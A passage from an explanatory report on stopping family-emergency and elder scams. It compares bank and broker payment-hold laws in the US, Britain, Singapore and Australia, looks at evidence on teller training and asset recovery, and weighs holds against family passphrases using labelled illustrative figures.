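A bank teller's questions may not stop the same share of payments after both kinds of call, because they depend on the customer starting to doubt the story or giving an answer that worries the teller. A woman who has just heard what sounded like her daughter crying may be harder to dissuade than one who noticed a strange voice. If questions stopped 30% of payments after an actor's call but only 20% after a cloned-voice call, the actor's 20 payments would fall to 14 and the clone's 29 to 23.2, raising the ratio from 1.45 to 1.66. A bank that can hold the money doesn't need to change the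 customer's mind immediately.

### American brokers, funds and banks

The clearest American rules cover investment accounts. FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, allows a brokerage firm under Rule 2165 to hold a payment when the firm reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The customer must be 65 or older, or a younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment. In its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US markets, extended the rule to sales of securities, so a firm can also stop a customer from selling shares to pay a criminal.

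A hold initially lasts 15 to 25 business days. The firm can add 30 more after reporting the matter to a regulator or court, for a maximum of 55, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to raise the maximum to 145 business days. It also proposed a new Rule 2166, which would let firms delay a suspicious payment by up to 10 business days for a customer of any age. Comments on both proposals were due by 30 September.

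FINRA's Rule 4512 covers trusted contacts, people customers name in advance for the firm to call if it is worried. This could be especially useful against family-emergency scams. If a caller has ordered a grandmother to tell nobody, the firm can still call her son, who may know that the grandson is at work. In total, 42% of investors have named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and nearly half of the rest say they would if asked. FINRA wants to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact".

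Congress has moved to extend similar powers to mutual funds. Almazora (2026), in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, reports that the Senate approved the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act on 18 November 2026, after the House passed it 414 to 2. As of 19 November, the bill still needed the president's signature. Funds that opted in would have to ask account holders to name a trusted contact.

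None of this would have helped Susan Donald, who withdrew her $9,000 from a credit union. Banks and credit unions depend mostly on state law because, according to AARP, no federal rule authorises them to step in when they see a scam in progress. In March 2025, about half the states had laws allowing banks to hold suspicious transactions. By October 2026 at least 33 did, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Senate OKs bill allowing banks to freeze senior fraud* (2026). The bill in that article, which the Pennsylvania Senate passed 47 to 2, would let banks freeze a transaction for seven days and let officials extend the freeze for 15.

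Other states allow longer holds. Georgia's law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a bank to have "reasonable cause to suspect" the exploitation of an elderly or disabled adult, according to the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Financial Institution Transaction Hold Authority*. North Carolina's new law allows holds of up to 30 days and requires banks to keep records for five years, according to PaymentsJournal's *N.C. Banks Can Freeze Some Payments for 30 Days*.

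These laws generally permit holds but don't require them, as law professor Prentiss Cox told AARP. A bank risks angering a customer and perhaps being sued if it holds a genuine payment, but it usually loses nothing by paying out a cash withdrawal the customer asked for. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of holding payments by protecting banks from liability. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *DFR Act 23 of 2025 Section 17 Report* recommends this protection alongside voluntary holds.

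### Britain, Singapore and Australia

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a criminal, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The limit was £85,000 when the rule began. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule gives banks a strong financial reason to stop suspicious transfers, but it doesn't cover cash, so they have less to lose when an older customer withdraws money to give to a scammer's courier.

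In Britain, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 also let a bank delay a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The normal limit is the end of the next business day.

Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, a police officer who reasonably believes someone is about to send money to a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's accounts for 30 days, and can renew the order up to five times. The police intend these orders as a last resort, for people whom neither their bank nor their family can dissuade.

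Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires businesses in industries the government designates to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with heavy fines for those that don't. The government chose banks, phone companies and digital platforms as the first industries. The act doesn't require payment holds, but it protects businesses from liability for up to 28 days if they take proportionate action, such as blocking a payment, while investigating a suspected scam.

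| Rule | Who decides | Longest hold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers, Rule 2165 | The firm | 55 business days | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or an impaired adult |
| US mutual funds, bill of 2026 | The fund or its agent | 25 business days, or longer with a court or state regulator | Reasonable suspicion, for the same groups |
| Georgia banks | The bank | 15 business days, with extensions | Reasonable cause to suspect exploitation of an elderly or disabled adult |
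| British banks | The bank | End of the fourth business day | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, at any age |
| Singapore | The police | 30 days, with up to five renewals | Reasonable belief that the person will pay a scammer, at any age |

All of these delays are much longer than needed to stop a family-emergency scam. The long American holds suit investment and romance fraud, in which the victim may go on believing for months. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them didn't know it was a scam.

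### What the measurements show

The best evidence on bank employees comes from AARP's 2018 pilot of BankSafe, its online course for bank and credit union staff. The pilot included 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 institutions, and researchers at Virginia Tech compared those who took the course with a control group. Over the next six months, trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, while those in the control group saved them $70, according to Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019).

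One customer may account for much of the difference between the trained and control groups. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that the trained group saved nearly $1 million and the control group $54,384, and it mentions a customer who avoided losing $500,000. At $70 per employee, the control group's total implies about 780 people, which leaves about 1,040 trained employees who together saved about $900,000. If one of them prevented the $500,000 loss, as the article implies, the remaining savings come to about $385 per trained employee, which is 5.5 times the control group's figure instead of 12 times.

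That would still be a large effect, but Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* also found that trained employees reported exploitation at four times the control group's rate. Training that encourages reporting may raise recorded savings more than actual savings. The study also covered all kinds of financial exploitation, including theft by relatives, so its figures don't show how often a teller stops a payment to a fake attorney.

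The evidence on hold laws is much weaker. The ABA Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Bankers Association, surveyed banks in September and October 2024. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025) reports that 54.5% of respondents in states with hold laws had used them to prevent exploitation, and that nearly 90% of banks elsewhere thought such a law would help. American Banker's *Banks say hold laws are helping stop elder financial abuse* puts the first figure at 50% and adds that banks often used the law less than once a month. The survey had no control group and didn't measure how much fraud the holds prevented.

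British banks and police also run the Banking Protocol, under which branch staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded call the police to the branch. The value of the interrupted withdrawals is useful to know, but some of those customers would have changed their minds anyway, and there is no control group to show how many.

The same difficulty affects the newer powers in Britain and Singapore. Britain's longer payment delays took effect nationwide on 30 October 2024 and Singapore's restriction orders did so on 1 July 2025, so neither country has a comparison region without the power. Britain's reimbursement rule also started three weeks before the longer delays, so either could explain a fall in losses.

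The American states are better places to study the effect of these laws because they adopted them at different times. Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts* dates Idaho's law to July 2025, a year before Georgia's. Researchers could compare the change in older people's losses in each state that adopted a law with the change in states that had no new law. FBI complaints miss too many victims to be a good measure of those losses, but the records that North Carolina banks must now keep would show what happened to each payment the banks held.

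### Getting the money back

A victim who discovers the fraud after paying may recover the money if it is still in another bank account. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze such accounts. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal.

One of these freezes later helped another victim. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property wired over $1.3 million to a fraudster, and the team froze the account that received it. In April a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and the banks could recall the city's money because of the earlier freeze.

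The 58% applies only to the cases the team took on, which were mostly large transfers reported quickly. The frozen money was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. Among people aged 60 and over, the team acted in 642 cases and froze half the money involved, $32.9 million of $65.4 million. That was only 0.4% of the $7.7 billion that older people reported losing.

Family-emergency scams can have made up very few of the 642 cases. The three largest groups were tech-support and account-takeover fraud (360), business email fraud (104) and investment fraud (64), so the confidence and romance category, which includes family-emergency scams, had at most 64. The average case involving an older person was also about $102,000, far more than the $9,000 or $15,000 in a typical family-emergency story, and banks cannot freeze cash that a courier has taken.

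### One right flag in 144

A bank has to notice a suspicious withdrawal before it can question or delay it, and fraud is so rare that most of the withdrawals it flags will be genuine. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 withdrawal in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a screening system catches 70% of the fraudulent withdrawals and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. Out of a million withdrawals, the system would flag 70 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones, so only about 1 flag in 144 would be correct.

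A bank can raise far fewer false alarms for each fraud it catches by screening only the riskiest withdrawals. Suppose it screens only large cash withdrawals that are unusual for an older customer, which make up 1% of all withdrawals but 60% of frauds. The same system now catches 42 frauds and wrongly flags 99 genuine withdrawals, so about 30% of its flags are correct.

This misses 28 of the frauds that the first screen caught. The bank can recover some of them by making the system more sensitive within the smaller group. If the system catches 90% of the frauds there and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine withdrawals, it finds 54 frauds.

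| What the bank screens | Frauds caught, out of 100 | Genuine withdrawals flagged | Flags for each fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All withdrawals | 70 | 9,999 | 144 |
| Large, unusual cash withdrawals by older customers | 42 | 99 | 3.4 |
| The same group, with a more sensitive system | 54 | 497 | 10 |

*Invented figures, per million withdrawals.*

If a teller spends five minutes asking questions about each flag, screening everything takes 12 hours of work for each fraud caught, while the last version takes about 51 minutes. Either would be worth the time to save $9,000, but screening everything also makes nearly 10,000 customers answer a teller's questions.

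Holding every flagged withdrawal would be far worse for genuine customers than questioning them, so a bank should hold only the withdrawals that still look suspicious after questioning. Suppose the answers clear 90% of the genuine customers but also 30% of the victims, because the caller has coached them. In the last version of the screen, the bank would then hold about 38 fraudulent withdrawals and 50 genuine ones, so nearly half of its holds would be correct.

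Criminals can adapt to a rule based on transaction size. A $5,000 threshold would have covered Donald's withdrawal and Sharon Brightwell's, but not the four smaller payments that Deborah Del Mastro and her husband sent to Mexico. A bank could add up a customer's withdrawals over several days, although this would still miss a victim who split them between accounts at two banks.

### Overriding a competent adult

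Critics of holds argue that competent adults have the right to spend their own money, and that a bank shouldn't overrule a 70-year-old woman because it dislikes her reasons. The objection is stronger when a rule starts at a fixed age. Most 65-year-olds can manage their affairs, yet such a rule lets a firm delay their payments when it couldn't delay a younger person's. A mistaken hold can also do harm, for example if a grandson really has crashed his car and needs a lawyer.

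Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, supports intervention when a firm sees warning signs but objects to "months-long freezes, account holds, or intrusive data collection" for customers who have done nothing wrong. FINRA defends the length of holds on the grounds that official investigations take time. The National Adult Protective Services Association told it that they can last longer than a year.

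The best reply to the broader objection is that a delay can serve the customer's own goal. Donald wanted to get her grandson out of jail, but he wasn't in jail. A delay that lets her find this out doesn't override her choice, because she would never have chosen to give $9,000 to a stranger. Delaying a genuine payment is also a smaller mistake than letting a fraudulent one through, because a payment that arrives a day late can usually still serve its purpose, while cash given to a courier is almost always lost.

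This reply justifies only a delay long enough to check the story. A call to the grandson or the trusted contact should show within a day or so whether a family emergency is real, and after that the bank has little reason to hold the money. The reply is weaker for a romance scam, where a customer may have heard all the warnings and still want to send money to someone they have never met. Singapore's restriction orders go furthest in such cases, because they can stop people who insist on paying.

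A bank can avoid much of the conflict by asking customers beforehand. It could offer everyone a one-day delay on unusually large withdrawals. Customers who accepted could switch the delay off only after a waiting period. A customer who chose the delay while calm can hardly complain that the bank is overruling her when it holds a withdrawal that a caller is rushing her to make. FINRA's proposed Rule 2166 would also remove the objection about age, because it covers all adults.

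### How the money gets past the bank

Some victims already have cash at home, so no bank sees the payment. Most have to withdraw it first, which gives the bank one chance to intervene. Callers know this, which is why Donald went to the bank with a cover story about home improvements.

If a teller asks only what the money is for, the customer can give the false answer the caller prepared. It is probably better to ask whether anyone has told her to keep the withdrawal secret or coached her on what to say at the bank. She can still lie, but the question makes her think about an instruction that should worry her. The caller may also be listening on her phone, so a printed card describing the scam could work better than a conversation.

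Couriers also collect gold. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints of such scams, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Most of these victims probably had to move money out of a bank or investment account to buy the gold, so a hold could have prevented large losses.

Gift cards are harder for banks to control because a victim can buy them in a supermarket with an ordinary debit card, which leaves a cashier rather than a teller to question the purchase. AARP found that a shop employee had warned one in four people who were buying gift cards for a scammer, and it cites research in which potential victims avoided losing money more than half the time when a third party intervened. Together, these figures suggest that cashiers stop roughly one in eight of these purchases. That share might rise to half if every buyer were warned, although cashiers may now be warning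 the buyers who already look worried.

Shops that send money transfers have a similar responsibility. The FTC accused Walmart of processing transfers for fraud victims without properly training its employees or warning customers. In 2025 Walmart paid $10 million to settle the case and agreed to provide the service only if it takes effective steps to prevent such transfers.

Cryptocurrency kiosks take cash and send cryptocurrency to whatever address the customer enters. No employee is there to ask questions, and nobody can recall the payment. The bank sees only a cash withdrawal, perhaps an hour earlier. A limit on each customer's daily purchases can act as a hold. California, for example, caps kiosk transactions at $1,000 a day, so a victim would need nine days to send $9,000 through one company's machines, and would probably speak to the grandson being impersonated before then.

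### Holds compared with passphrases

To compare a hold with a passphrase, we need to know what share of the expected loss each could prevent. In the earlier example, passphrases would stop 12.6% of otherwise successful calls if 30% of families had one, and 42% if every family did. If losses are about the same size in every family, passphrases would prevent the same shares of the expected loss.

The more sensitive screen described above can be used to estimate how much holds prevent. Suppose the 60 frauds in the group it covers average $10,000 and the other 40 average $2,000, so the group accounts for 88% of the money. Also suppose the screen catches 90% of the group's money, the bank still holds 70% of what is caught after asking questions, and 80% of the victims learn the truth before the hold ends. If three-quarters of the money stolen through these calls passes through a bank that could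 stop it, holds prevent 0.88 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 33% of the losses.

That assumes every bank uses holds. If only 55% do, about the share in the ABA survey, the figure falls to 18%.

| Defence | Share of losses prevented at partial adoption | Share prevented if everyone adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Passphrase | 12.6% | 42% |
| Bank holds | 18% | 33% |
| Both | 29% | 61% |

*Invented figures. Partial adoption means 30% of families for passphrases and 55% of banks for holds. The last row assumes that the two defences work independently.*

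Bank holds and passphrases fail for different reasons, so together they prevent much more than either does alone. A hold can work even when the customer is too convinced or too frightened to ask for a passphrase, but it doesn't protect cash kept at home or stop payments by gift card.

Holds may also be easier to spread, because a few thousand banks could adopt them, whereas passphrases need tens of millions of families to agree on a word and practise using it. The estimate for holds is less reliable, though, because it multiplies five guesses. The most doubtful is how many coached victims a teller would still stop. If the bank held only 35% of the flagged frauds after its questions instead of 70%, universal holds would prevent about 17% of losses, less than half of what universal passphrases would prevent.
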